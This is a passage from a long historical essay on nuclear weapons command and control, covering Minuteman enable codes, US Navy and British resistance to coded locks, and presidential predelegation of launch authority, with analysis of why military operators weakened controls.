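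The location of the code matters more than its digits, and SAC's historians established where it was. Blair quotes a passage from their 1977 volume in which SAC had to "eliminate the LCC's independent launch capability" by removing the enable code from the launch control centre (LCC). The passage therefore documents that the crew's own centre had held everything needed to unlock the missiles, whether the code was a row of zeros or a string of digits that no crew member ever saw. Nuclear Companion likewise states that each centre had the entire enable code before 1977.

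Crews could check an order against their authentication codes, but the lock did not stop them from launching without an order. If the Air Force meant to include the enable code in its statement about codes kept outside the centres, the statement was correct for 1978 but wrong for 1973.

It is harder to say whether SAC neutralised a finished lock or the lock was never finished. In 2004 Blair wrote that "the locks were activated in 1977", which suggests that someone only had to choose a secret number. According to the command history, however, SAC also had to install a remodelled panel. The old panel may have been unable to use a code sent from outside, in which case McNamara never had the lock he remembered. But it is hard to see why anyone would build eight dials labelled for inserting a code if the digits were never going to change. The dials make "installed but inactive" the better description,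 though they don't show who decided to leave the lock that way.

### What the zeros could not do

Some retellings contain simple errors. Gizmodo gave the number of missiles as fifty, but that was one squadron in a force of about a thousand. Its headline also gave the period as twenty years, which is too long because the new panels came less than fifteen years after the first missile went on alert. Gizmodo added that SAC set the zeros almost as soon as McNamara left office, but Blair's essay gives no date for the decision. Commonplace Facts claimed that SAC adopted the zeros in response to Kennedy's order, but that order did not apply to Minuteman.

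The eight zeros were a code for the missile's launch system, and treating them as a code for the warhead is a more important error. McNamara and Blair called the lock a permissive action link, which fits the Defense Department definition that Commonplace Facts reproduces, since it covers devices that prevent launching as well as arming. But the name makes it easy to imagine that dialling eight zeros would set off a bomb.

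The zeros could not launch a missile by themselves, either. An Air Force officer quoted in F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button* compares enabling a missile to cocking a single-action pistol. In Blair's time, both officers then had to turn their keys at the same moment, and the National Park Service's *Missileers* explains that the locks were too far apart for one person to reach both. The Park Service's *EWO Countdown* adds that the launch also needed a second "vote" from another launch centre or an airborne command post. Blair pointed out, however, that one crew's vote would be enough in some circumstances, such as when its centre was the only one to survive an attack.

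A single deranged officer, the first danger on Wiesner's 1962 list, therefore faced real obstacles in a Minuteman centre. The keys and the second vote already impeded unauthorised launch, so Blair went too far when he wrote that the 1977 change introduced a technical obstacle to it "for the first time". But officers who agreed to act together could overcome both obstacles, and until 1977 they did not need a code from anyone above them.

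### Why the code left the launch centre

SAC removed the code because it wanted fewer crews. In the early years, both officers had to stay awake while below ground. Two crews therefore went to each site and took turns resting upstairs, according to *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* (2016). Tours could last forty hours. Craig Manson, a former missile officer quoted by the National Park Service, called it "horrible" to alternate eight hours below with eight hours above and then drive home after a night awake.

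Starting in July 1977, a programme called Rivet Save replaced this with a single crew on a 24-hour shift. Nobody can stay alert for 24 hours several times a month, so one officer had to be allowed to sleep in the capsule while the other kept watch. That left one person awake with the controls of ten nuclear missiles, the situation the two-person rule existed to prevent. SAC's historians wrote that Rivet Save needed equipment changes to prevent an unauthorised launch "while one crewmember slept".

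SAC removed the enable code from the centre and installed a panel that could unlock the missiles only after the crew entered a code that arrived with the launch order. The programme also put tamper-evident seals on the equipment. The Association of Air Force Missileers' *Positive Enabel System Seal*, a page where the veterans' group sells a training version, dates the original seal to 1976 and gives the same purpose, to let one crew member sleep. Incoming crews inspected the seals when they took over, so they would probably discover in the morning if an officer had tampered with the panel at night.

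The number of missile crews authorised for Strategic Air Command fell from 1,185 at the end of 1976 to 985 a year later and 885 at the end of 1978. This was a cut of a quarter in two years, while the number of Minuteman missiles rose slightly. Nuclear Companion puts the reduction at a third, but for Minuteman crews only. The two figures are consistent if about 285 of the crews served the older Titan missiles, which is plausible for a force of 57 Titans.

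Blair and Garry Brewer published an article in 1977 urging the government to activate the locks, but it probably had little to do with their activation that year. The economic motive is documented, the seals had been installed the year before, and Blair's 2015 reply attributes the change to the cuts in launch crews. His 2004 essay could suggest that the article was the cause, because it mentions the article and reports in the next sentence that the locks were activated that year. The essay also says that after leaving the Air Force he had pressed it to consider what terrorists might do in a launch centre.

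SAC gained more protection than it had set out to replace. Two officers could conspire to get around the two-person rule, but they couldn't unlock a missile without a code held at a higher headquarters, and neither could intruders who forced them to cooperate. Kennedy's advisers had wanted this kind of protection for the weapons in Europe, but Minuteman got it as a by-product of a plan to save on staff.

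The new Minuteman codes also reduced readiness less than General Lemnitzer's objections of 1962 implied. The launch order contained the code, so a crew that received the whole order also had the code. SAC's crews could no longer launch without an order, but the military kept control of the codes. By Blair's account, several military commands, rather than the president, held them, so the loss of Washington would not necessarily disarm the missiles. The Air Force now changes the launch and enable codes every year, using material from the National Security Agency, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *20AF completes first NAF-wide remote code change*.

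### Sleeping on alert

Rivet Save officially allowed one officer to sleep, but Blair wrote that crews had been "sleeping on the job all along" and that the Air Force had knowingly ignored it. If so, the two-person rule was already weaker than it looked. Before 1977, crews also needed no outside code to unlock the missiles, so an officer who dozed off left a colleague alone with equipment that held everything needed to unlock ten of them.

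Only one witness says the crews did this routinely, though that witness had been there. Manson confirms only the rule, recalling that "you were not supposed to sleep" on the underground shift. He also remembers driving home after being up all night, which suggests that some crews obeyed it. The practice is easy to believe given the hours, but it is hard to document because usually only the two people breaking the rule could see it happen.

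Blair also objected to the napping that the rules allowed. In his 2008 letter he called it a violation of the two-person rule that the Air Force tolerated for economic reasons, and wrote that it was "not rare" for the officer on watch to fall asleep as well. He repeated some wilder stories, including one in which a departing crew stole the authentication codes and sent them back down under the covers of the dinner plates. He wrote only that readers should not find this impossible, so the story is barracks lore rather than evidence.

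In April and May 2013, two Minuteman crews, one in North Dakota and one in Montana, deliberately left the blast door of their launch centre open while one officer slept. Air Force rules let one officer nap only if the door was closed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny* reports that the Air Force punished both crews. The crews still did not have the unlock code, which was no longer kept in the room.

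## American and British forces that went without coded locks

For more than three decades, the US Navy persuaded the government not to fit coded locks on its ballistic missile submarines. The British services also kept coded locks off their nuclear weapons, and Britain's missile submarines still have none.

While an exemption from coded locks lasts, it gives no more protection than a Minuteman lock set to all zeros, but the people in charge know about it. Robert McNamara thought that Minuteman had working locks, so he had no reason to order better ones. Officials in Washington could know that submarines had no coded locks, because naval officers and their critics argued about the exemption in print. A sceptical senator could make the Navy justify it.

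### The Navy's case

In 1962 even Congressman Holifield's committee disliked the idea of locks aboard American ships. Admiral Holland, a former director of nuclear warfare on the Navy staff, recalled in the Naval Submarine League's *On Crimson Tide* that pressure for them began in the late 1970s. It came first from advocates of land-based missiles, who were competing with submarines for money, and later from academics.

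The Navy's main answer was that an unauthorized launch would need too many people. Mel Lyman, a retired submariner, described the procedure in *Crimson Tide*, a Naval Submarine League article correcting the 1995 film about a mutiny on a missile submarine. The captain and the executive officer, the second in command, each had to announce the release of nuclear weapons before the missile crew would act. John Weinstein, who worked for the Navy at the time, wrote for the League in about 1988 that different officers held the various keys. A two-man team checked the launch message, as did the captain and the executive officer.

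This was a sound argument against the fear of one deranged officer, and stronger than any the Air Force could make for Minuteman, where Rivet Save had left one officer awake in a launch centre. It was weaker against senior officers acting together or making the same mistake, because most of the crew never saw the order and relied on what those officers announced. Weinstein also quoted a 1984 Navy memorandum stating that no submarine commander was "empowered" to fire without specific authorisation. The memorandum settled who had the authority to launch but did not address the critics' concern about who was able to do so.

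The Navy was right that nobody was likely to seize a submarine on patrol. No foreign troops had custody of its missiles, and an attacker would first have to find it. The Navy did accept locks on some weapons, such as nuclear depth charges, to protect them when they were ashore and easier to steal.

The lack of coded locks was harder to justify on these grounds for surface ships. In February 1990 the Navy was putting nuclear cruise missiles on many of its smaller ships, and independent experts feared that more sailors would have access to them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Asks U.S.-Soviet ‘Fail-Safe Review’ to Avert an Unwarranted Missile Launch* (1990). The government eventually dealt with this by removing the weapons. A review announced in the Department of Defense's *DOD Review Recommends Reduction in Nuclear Force* (1994) ended the option of carrying nuclear weapons on surface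 ships.

Defenders of the exemption also argued that a submarine might never receive the code. This concern had some basis. In 1988 the U.S. Naval Institute published a warning that accurate Soviet weapons could destroy some of the radio stations that submarines depended on. But Weinstein wrote at about the same time that a launch order from Washington would reach the submarines, and he listed the aircraft, ships and ground stations that would relay it. He also cited analyses by an agency outside the Navy, which had found almost unbroken contact with submarines on alert over two decades. Weinstein was arguing against cuts to the submarine force, so he had a reason to sound confident. Still, the Navy could hardly defend its missiles on the grounds that radio contact was reliable while also claiming that it was too unreliable for locks.

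Poor communications would have been a weak argument for leaving coded locks off submarines anyway. Jerome Wiesner had answered that objection in 1962 by saying that the code could be sent wherever the order could, and this applied to submarines too.

Some of the resistance had little to do with any of this. Jerry Miller, whose letter in the Naval Submarine League's *Discussions* had complained about people who did not understand "special trust and confidence", also warned of an "organized effort" to put locks on Trident. His evidence was a Harvard conference in February 1986. An Admiral G. E. Miller, apparently the same man, then published "Who Needs PALs?" in the Naval Institute's magazine, *Proceedings*, in July 1988. In a footnote, he repeated a claim that the FBI had linked the Center for Defense Information, a research group with retired officers among its leaders, to Soviet disinformation.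 Rear Admiral Eugene Carroll, the group's deputy director, replied in the magazine's *Comment and Discussion* section (1988) that the FBI report made no such link.

### The Kirkpatrick committee

Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, called in February 1990 for a "fail-safe review" of the safeguards on American nuclear weapons. He hoped President George H. W. Bush would challenge the Soviet Union to do the same. Nunn wanted the Pentagon to run the review, but with experts who were not already responsible for the weapons' safety. He said that if the Pentagon refused, he would try to arrange one through the Senate.

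The defense secretary, Dick Cheney, set up a committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, with a retired admiral as her deputy. *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which Nunn later co-founded, describes the committee's work. Cheney's charter required the committee to consider whether coded controls on weapons at sea were desirable and feasible, so the Navy's exemption was on the agenda from the start. The committee took briefings from authorities outside government, had people argue against its conclusions to test them, and took account of dissent within its study groups.

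Much of the 1992 report is still classified, but Lyman published its main recommendation for submarines, which was that the Navy lock a component needed for launch in an onboard safe. The crew would be unable to open the safe until a message from outside the submarine supplied the combination. Lyman insisted that this was use control and not a PAL, because it did not lock individual missiles. The distinction is correct, but with either device the crew could not launch without a code or combination from outside.

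Cheney ordered the Navy to comply, and President Clinton later made the requirement a presidential directive. In September 1994 the Department of Defense announced that all American nuclear weapons systems, including submarines, would have coded control devices by 1997. The Navy installed its device in every missile submarine in the summer of 1997 and had it fully in force on 1 October, five years after the recommendation. The locks that Kennedy ordered for Europe had taken at least fourteen years.

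### Why the Navy accepted a device

According to Lyman, the committee recommended the change for two reasons. With the Cold War over, it was willing to have the submarine force "stand a little further back in the fox-hole" if that reduced the risk of nuclear war. The device would also help the captain confirm that a launch order was genuine. He already checked each order against a sealed code on board, and an order that also contained the combination to the safe would give him a second, independent check.

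Neither reason for the safe was that a crew might launch without orders. Lyman wrote that the committee had examined this fear and found it as "fallacious" as it had been during the Cold War. He is the only source for this, and he was defending his old service. The safe still constrains the crew, whatever the official reason for it. A device that helps a captain recognise a real order is easier to accept than one that guards against him, and the Navy did not have to agree that its crews needed a control.

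The Navy also controlled the design. Its engineers required that the device not delay a launch, lengthen the launch message or make the missiles less reliable. By Lyman's account, it met these requirements, and it had worked as designed through more than a year of exercises and test launches.

If the lock reduced readiness so little in 1997, readiness was probably not the only objection in 1987. Part of the reason may have been technical, since the Navy needed the National Security Agency's help to deliver the combination within the existing message, which may not have been possible in the 1960s. But Weinstein's evidence suggests that the radio links had been good enough for years.

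The end of the Cold War made the Navy and its overseers more willing to use that capacity. This effect is hard to separate from that of an outside review, because the end of the Cold War also led to the review. Nunn proposed it three months after the Berlin Wall opened, when Americans were worried about Soviet weapons in regions with ethnic unrest and the United States had a reason to set an example. William Perry, the second defense secretary after Cheney, said in 1994 that the changes reflected "the changed political situation at the end of the Cold War".

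An outside review in favourable times was probably not enough by itself to get a control adopted. The committee also studied devices that would destroy a missile launched by mistake while it was in flight. The Air Force and the Navy both opposed them because an enemy might learn to trigger them, and there is no public sign that the United States ever adopted them. Gower (2019) reports in *United Kingdom* that nobody can redirect or destroy a British Trident missile after launch. Britain draws these missiles from a pool it shares with the US Navy. The committee's advice on the devices is not public, so it may have rejected them itself. But the proposal that went through was the one the Navy could adopt without giving an enemy a way to stop its missiles.

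Some officers never accepted the argument for coded locks. Holland wrote in 1999 that people who still wanted more devices actually wanted nuclear disarmament. He argued that such constraints are costly and "downplay the importance" of selection, training and procedure.

### Britain's bomb and its key

Britain had also bought the Trident II missile, so the American engineers could not change any equipment the two navies shared. The new control therefore covered only the US fleet.

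British forces had gone without coded locks since long before Trident. BASIC's *A History of the UK WE 177* (2019) traces the development of the WE.177 bomb back to 1959. The bomb entered service with the Royal Air Force (RAF) in 1966 and later with the Royal Navy, and the RAF kept it until 1998. In November 2007 the BBC programme *Newsnight* revealed that the RAF had armed its bombs by turning a key like one for a bicycle lock, with no other security on the bomb itself (World Socialist Web Site, 2007).

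BEagle (2017), a pseudonymous contributor to a pilots' forum, recalled that each weapon had its own key, that no other would fit, and that a two-person rule like the American one applied whenever anyone opened the panel. An anonymous post is weak evidence, but it does not contradict *Newsnight*, which referred only to security "on the bomb itself". The RAF had procedures around the bomb and a simple lock on it. A physical key can restrain the people at an air base only if someone else holds it, and neither account establishes who did.

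*Newsnight* also reported that the government's chief scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, had recommended coded locks in the 1960s. The Royal Navy reportedly answered that it would be "invidious" to suggest that its officers might defy their orders. This account comes second-hand from a partisan website, so the gist of the Navy's answer is safer to rely on than the wording. The objection resembles Miller's complaint about trust.

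### Trident and the letter of last resort

John Gower, a retired rear admiral formerly responsible for nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, gives a different reason for the lack of locks today. British Trident submarines have no PALs, physical or electronic, because of what the government calls its "last resort" policy. Each new prime minister writes a letter to the captain of every missile submarine, with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the government and its communications. The captain may open it only after a long series of checks. If launching required a code from London, the captain could not carry out an instruction to retaliate after such an attack. Gower infers that each submarine sails with all the information it needs to launch.

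This argument follows from British policy and is better than wounded pride. The policy differs from that of the US Navy, whose captains were never supposed to fire without a message. But the argument does not justify the lack of coded locks on the WE.177, which was not the weapon of last resort once submarines had taken over that role. It is also weaker in peacetime than in a crisis. British missiles have had no targets set since 1994 and are at several days' notice to fire, and Gower himself considers a surprise attack extremely unlikely at present. The government could in principle keep the missiles locked in quiet periods and release the code when tension rose. But a surprise attack might then leave the submarine unable to respond, which British policy is designed to rule out.

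The remaining controls are procedural. Two people handle the prime minister's order at every stage, and two officers on the submarine, neither of them the captain, check that it is genuine.

A reply beneath Gower's paper shows how much this depends on officers' private intentions. Robert Forsyth, who was second in command of a Polaris submarine before leaving the Royal Navy in 1981, wrote that he and his captain had agreed not to fire at once if they saw no sign that Britain was under attack. If the BBC was still broadcasting *The Archers*, a long-running radio serial, they would pause and perhaps break radio silence to ask. Gower called this insubordination and wrote that it had left a "gaping hole" in British and NATO security. Forsyth replied that they had been prepared to fire in the circumstances their briefing described, and only wanted to avoid starting a nuclear war by mistake.

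The Royal Navy argued against locks on the grounds that its officers would carry out their orders. In this case, the two most senior officers on a submarine had agreed on their own conditions for a launch without their superiors knowing. Their agreement made a launch less likely, but procedure would have been no better at revealing an agreement that made one more likely.

### What a clean record can show

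The strongest evidence for trusting people and procedures is that nobody is known to have launched a nuclear weapon from an American or British submarine without authority. This record shows that the procedures were not so loose that ordinary anger, drink or mental illness led to a launch in peacetime, and the crews deserve credit for that.

The absence of unauthorised launches is much weaker evidence against small risks than against large ones. Britain has kept a missile submarine at sea continuously since 1969. If the chance of an unauthorised launch had been as high as 2% a year, fifty years without one would still happen more than a third of the time. The American fleet has had many more submarines at sea, so its record rules out smaller risks. But even a thousand submarine-years without a launch would be unsurprising if the risk were one in a thousand per submarine per year. No navy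 could show from its patrol record that the risk is anywhere near the one-in-a-billion limit that the US government sets for accidental detonations, so the case for safety has to rest on the quality of the procedures.

No missile submarine on patrol is known to have faced the conditions in which a rogue or mistaken launch is most likely, when a crew has lost contact with its government and believes that a war has begun.

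The record also does not show whether trust prevents unauthorised launches as well as locks do, because forces with locks have had no known unauthorised launches either. Minuteman crews had none before 1977, when they needed no outside code. If a clean record proves that submarines did not need a lock, it proves the same about Minuteman, but Strategic Air Command did not rely on that record when it introduced Rivet Save.

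## Authority to use nuclear weapons given in advance

Before 1997 an American submarine crew could launch its missiles without a code from outside, but it had no authority to do so without an order. From the late 1950s, however, presidents secretly authorised some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in stated emergencies without asking again, a practice called predelegation. The presidents loosened this control themselves, so nobody had to disobey or deceive them.

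The rule Eisenhower relaxed was only about a decade old. After the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, President Truman barred further atomic bombing without his express authority (Arms Control Today, 2025).

### What Eisenhower approved

In April 1956 President Eisenhower gave advance authority to use nuclear weapons against aircraft attacking the United States. In May 1957 he approved a wider authorisation that added attacks from the sea, the defence of US forces abroad, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. According to *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, a 1958 analysis by James Lay, the National Security Council's executive secretary, the wider authorisation would take effect only after the Department of Defense had written detailed instructions and Eisenhower had approved them. Writing and approving the instructions took until late 1959.

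Eisenhower was responsible for some of the delay. At a meeting in June 1958 he said that giving the authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", although he accepted that speed might require more delegation (Burr 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*). That December he asked whether a commander would decide, if an enemy submarine fired two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of his force. He also brought up the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937 (Office of the Historian, *Memorandum of Conference with the President*). He did not want a commander to turn such an incident into a major attack.

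The final instructions went to the heads of SAC, European Command and Atlantic Command, among others. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* calls these officers "Authorizing Commanders". They could use nuclear weapons when an emergency clearly left no time to get a decision from the president or a successor. The reason the Chiefs gave was that an attack might disrupt communications. Each commander had to make sure nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation", and the authority lapsed as soon as he could reach the president.

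The advance authority covered an attack on US forces overseas only if it was against "major" forces and made "with the evident intention of rendering them militarily ineffective", according to the National Security Archive (2001). But the attack did not have to be nuclear. Burr points out that if Soviet-led forces had overrun the Americans in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the commander in Europe could have responded with nuclear weapons.

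Lay had found another weakness in the 1958 draft, which let a commander assume that an unidentified attacking submarine or aircraft was Soviet or Chinese. Lay asked whether it might belong to a Middle Eastern country instead. Censors have removed so much of the final text that it is unclear whether anyone fixed this.

### Kennedy and Johnson

In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy warned the new president, John F. Kennedy, that a commander who could not reach him might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy let the instructions stand, and they remained in force through the Berlin and Cuban crises, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). He ordered locks for the weapons in Europe but also left the commander there with authority to use them without his further approval.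 The two policies were compatible because the locks were mainly meant to stop allied pilots, stray soldiers and rash units, while predelegation gave authority to a handful of the most senior officers. However, those officers could use the locked weapons only if they could get the codes.

Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, also had doubts. In January 1963 he told other officials that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide to launch. Fourteen months later he recommended that President Johnson approve updated instructions. Johnson approved them on 26 March 1964, understanding them to be "basically the same" as Eisenhower's. McNamara attached one observation to his recommendation, but censors blacked it out in the released copy.

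Bundy's *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*, written for Johnson that September, is the clearest summary of what the commanders could do.

| Emergency | Duty to contact the president first | Permitted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States by air or through space | None, if the delay would make the attack impossible to stop | Military targets in the air or at sea |
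| Imminent missile attack from the sea | None, if the delay would make the attack impossible to stop | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the United States, calling for retaliation | Every effort | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | "Every effort consistent with the preservation of his command" | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

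Commanders had the most freedom where nuclear explosions would do the least harm to civilians. Bundy traced this to Eisenhower, who thought a decision to use the weapons was much less serious if they would hit only military forces. The weak point is the last row, under which a commander could stop trying to get an answer if he thought he would lose his army while waiting. A crisis over Berlin was more likely to lead to this case than to any other.

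Bundy wrote the summary because predelegation had become an election issue. Barry Goldwater, Johnson's Republican opponent, had talked about it in public, and on 16 September Johnson said in Seattle that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. Bundy told him that this was inaccurate and open "to the charge of deception". He suggested admitting that instructions existed for some very special contingencies, but Johnson never corrected the statement.

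The retaliation order, codenamed Furtherance, was also less flexible than the president's own war plan, which let him hold back strikes on China if only the Soviet Union had attacked. The National Security Archive (2018) found that the order instructed commanders acting in the president's absence to launch an all-out attack on every country allied with Moscow or Beijing except Yugoslavia. Bundy's summary mentioned only the Soviet Union, so Johnson may not have learned from it that the attack would include other countries.

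Johnson's advisers proposed changes on 14 October 1968. Under the new instructions, commanders could retaliate against one country rather than both, could make a limited response, and would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, said of the old orders, "This was dangerous." The chairman of the Joint Chiefs recommended approval and said he had consulted all the Chiefs and the commanders (National Security Archive, *Notes of the Meeting*, 1968). Johnson signed the new instructions the next day.

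*U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes the old orders as requiring a full strike on both countries even after a conventional attack. That is probably too sweeping. According to Bundy's summary, the response to a conventional attack abroad was limited to the attacking forces, and according to the Archive's 2018 account, the all-out strike required confirmed nuclear explosions on American soil. Still, the military agreed in 1968 to give up a nuclear option it had held for nine years, which shows that operators do not always resist limits on their freedom to act.

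### Why a president would give authority away

A code or an order that only the president can send is useless if the president dies before sending it. General Lemnitzer had feared that failed communications would leave American weapons inoperative, and commanders of the land-based missiles had good reason to share his fear. In *Loose cannons* (2020), Bruce Blair wrote that a few dozen well-aimed warheads could have wrecked the American command system. The underground launch centres were vulnerable to blast, and their links to higher headquarters were likely to fail.

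The best hope was Looking Glass, a SAC command aircraft. One was always in the air with a general on board, so a surprise attack could not destroy it on the ground. Blair, who once served as a support officer for these aircraft, estimated that one would remain useful for only minutes to hours in a nuclear war. Its main long-range antenna was a three-mile wire that tended to jam as it unwound from the back of the plane. By the time the general was needed, there might be nobody left to authorize retaliation, so he needed the authority to order it himself.

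Predelegation also gave a living president less reason to rush. If he believes that nobody can retaliate after his death, he has a reason to launch as soon as radar and satellites report incoming missiles, which by Blair's estimate leaves him about six minutes to decide. If others can retaliate after he is dead, he can wait to find out whether the warning is false. Predelegation therefore lowered the risk that the president would start a nuclear war by mistake, although it raised the risk that a commander would.

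The secrecy is harder to explain as part of deterrence, because an enemy who does not know that commanders can retaliate may still think it worthwhile to destroy Washington. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles worried that allied governments would find out and restrict the use of American weapons on their territory, or even expel American forces. Eisenhower planned to let only six or seven commanders read the instructions.

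### How far down the authority went

Daniel Ellsberg (2017), who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, studied nuclear command in the Pacific around 1960 as a researcher for Admiral Harry Felt. In an interview, he said that Felt had passed his authority to use nuclear weapons to the Seventh Fleet and other commanders, who had passed it further down. The authority applied when communications failed, which happened in the Pacific for part of every day. *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*, a 1977 newspaper report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive, gives an example from Ellsberg. A major at Kunsan in South Korea had twelve aircraft, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb, and "felt he could order these planes into action" against targets in Russia and China.

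Eisenhower had tried to prevent this. As Lay quoted it, the 1957 authorisation could extend to the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces, but no lower. That included the commander of the Seventh Fleet but excluded a major at an airfield, who ranked far below the limit. In the National Security Archive's reading of the December 1958 meeting, Eisenhower also wanted nobody to pass the authority to such commanders without his specific approval.

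Ellsberg wrote, in a passage reproduced in the Green Party's *The Doomsday Machine Summary*, that the senior commanders had delegated further with Eisenhower's authorisation. That could be true of the fleet, but it is hard to reconcile with the declassified texts if it includes the major, who may have believed he had an authority that no one had put in writing. American bombs did not yet have coded locks in 1960, so that belief could have been enough for him to use the weapons.

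According to Blair, the authority later extended to officers of about two-star rank, including the general aboard Looking Glass. One of Blair's former superiors, who became SAC's deputy commander under President Reagan, told him after retiring that he could have ordered an all-out strategic attack at his own discretion.

Blair wrote that the military had also dispersed all the codes needed to send a valid launch order and unlock the weapons, and that the president had never held the launch authorisation codes. Some dispersal was unavoidable, since a general in an aircraft could not retaliate if the only codes had been destroyed in Washington. But it weakened the crews' main protection against a false order. Once many officers hold the authentication codes, a crew cannot tell from a correct code whether the president approved the order, and Blair said that missile officers like him would not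 have known. SAC's removal of the enable code from the launch centres in 1977 did not solve this problem, because it restrained the crews and not the headquarters above them.

### What happened after 1968

Declassified documents show that presidents from Eisenhower to Johnson gave military commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. Burr found Johnson's revised instructions in the files of Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, but found nothing to show whether Nixon kept them in force.

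The evidence for later years is mostly testimony. Blair wrote that every president through Reagan predelegated authority to use nuclear weapons, and that President Clinton and his defense secretary, William Perry, "quietly rolled back" the practice in about 1993. Blair learned of the change from long conversations with senior generals and reported that Perry confirmed it. Perry was in a position to know, so his confirmation is better evidence than rumor, but it reaches the public secondhand, through Blair.

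The 1998 Los Angeles Times article *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited unnamed sources who said that some elements of predelegation still existed. The White House would not comment. The sources' claim and the reported rollback could both be true if the rollback was partial, or if the sources meant the codes, which Blair said Clinton and Perry left where they were.

Clinton once defended the satchel of nuclear options that accompanies the president as a way to ensure that "only a civilian, elected leader" could decide to launch, according to the National Security Archive (2018). The remark is consistent with advance authority having been rolled back, but it is weak evidence, because Johnson had said much the same in Seattle while his commanders held written authority to use nuclear weapons.

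If Blair is right about the codes, the rollback did not fully restore control over the weapons. Clinton could cancel an officer's authority by letter, but he would have had to collect or change the codes to remove the officer's ability to use the weapons.

### Evasion and permission

SAC's all-zero Minuteman codes and Eisenhower's advance instructions both made it easier for the military to fire without the president. By Blair's account, SAC loosened the Minuteman lock without telling McNamara. An inspector independent of the operators can expose that kind of evasion. Eisenhower made his decision knowing what he was giving up, set limits and could have withdrawn the authority, so an inspector would have had nothing new to tell him. Anyone who thought he was wrong had to persuade him or his successor.

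Little evidence suggests that the armed forces forced predelegation on Eisenhower. He asked the Departments of State and Defense for a policy in March 1956. Smith and Bowie's *Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1957), written by two civilian officials at State, recommended accepting the plans for Strategic Air Command (SAC). Eisenhower kept sending the drafts back.

A president's signature does not always show that he controlled the decision, because he depends on his operators for much of what he knows. At the December 1958 meeting, Eisenhower asked how many weapons the bombers in one overseas area could carry on their first sortie, and no one there could give him a definite answer. General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, thought the military had also steered presidents' decisions. In remarks that Blair quotes, Butler said that operational commanders never accepted the national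 policy of being able to absorb a first strike and then retaliate. They built a system that "powerfully biased the president's decision process" towards launching before the first warheads arrived. Butler was talking about launch on warning, not predelegation, but the same thing can happen with any control. If operators design a system so that only one choice looks workable, getting the controlling authority's permission for that choice is close to evading its control.

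Officers can also end up evading controls as permission passes down the chain of command. If Ellsberg was right about Kunsan, a presidential letter that gave authority to no one below fleet commanders led to a major, several ranks lower, believing he could start a nuclear war. Each officer in between could have thought he was following the president's wishes.

Presidents answered to Congress and the voters, who could not object to Johnson's instructions in 1964 because he had told the country that he alone controlled the weapons. Predelegation was a lawful order to his commanders, but Johnson had secretly loosened a control that the public believed was in place, as SAC was later accused of doing to McNamara.

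## Why operators weakened nuclear controls

Eisenhower knowingly loosened his own control, but in the other cases most of the resistance came from the services that held the weapons. They usually argued that a control might stop a weapon from working when the country needed it. They may have been right, or the argument may have hidden other motives. Five explanations are plausible, and each implies something different about which controls operators would resist and when they would give in.

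- *Readiness*: superiors judge operators on whether the weapons will work on command. Operators should accept a control that costs them no readiness and welcome one that adds some.
- *Distrust*: officers take a lock as a sign that someone thinks they might disobey. They should object even to a perfectly reliable lock, but less if there is another reason for it.
- *Friction*: a control is a nuisance every day, while the event it guards against never seems to come. Operators should accept it at first and gradually stop observing it.
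- *Autonomy*: services want to run their own affairs. They should accept controls that they hold themselves and resist those that outsiders hold.
- *Reliability*: the operators were right that locks would block too many valid orders. Neutral experts should share their objections, which should fade as locks and communications improve.

### Feaver on assertive and delegative control

Peter Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) traces American policy on the custody of nuclear weapons from 1945 and distinguishes two ways of controlling them. Under assertive control, political leaders tightly control both the weapons and the decision to use them. Under delegative control, commanders in the field have the weapons and the freedom to act. Assertive control favours the "never" side of the always/never problem, while delegative control favours the "always" side.

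Giles Arceneaux, in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, objects that this scheme is static. Like Narang, he asks when a state hands over the ability to use its weapons, since every state must do so eventually. He adds a middle type, conditional control, in which leaders control the weapons centrally in peacetime and release them early in a crisis. Feaver seems to have accepted the point, since he later co-wrote a chapter with Arceneaux that Arceneaux cites in support of it.

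Arceneaux also counts a force with locks as delegative if its commanders can open them without political approval. By that test, Minuteman was under delegative control until 1977, although McNamara believed otherwise. It arguably remained so afterwards, if Blair was right that military commands held the new codes.

Feaver also offered an explanation, which is that leaders can delegate control of the weapons where soldiers reliably obey civilians, but keep it where they fear a coup. If so, a missing lock may be due more to leaders' trust in the military than to military resistance, which would fit the British case. But this explanation has held up less well than Feaver's categories because, as Arceneaux points out, it fails in South Asia. India has stable civil-military relations but very tight control, while Pakistan has had four military takeovers but plans to release its weapons to commanders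 early in a crisis.

### Sagan on organisational interests

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan used American archives to reconstruct a series of near-catastrophes with nuclear weapons. He was arguing against a school of researchers who studied "high reliability organizations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his summary of their view that well-designed organisations can compensate for human frailties.

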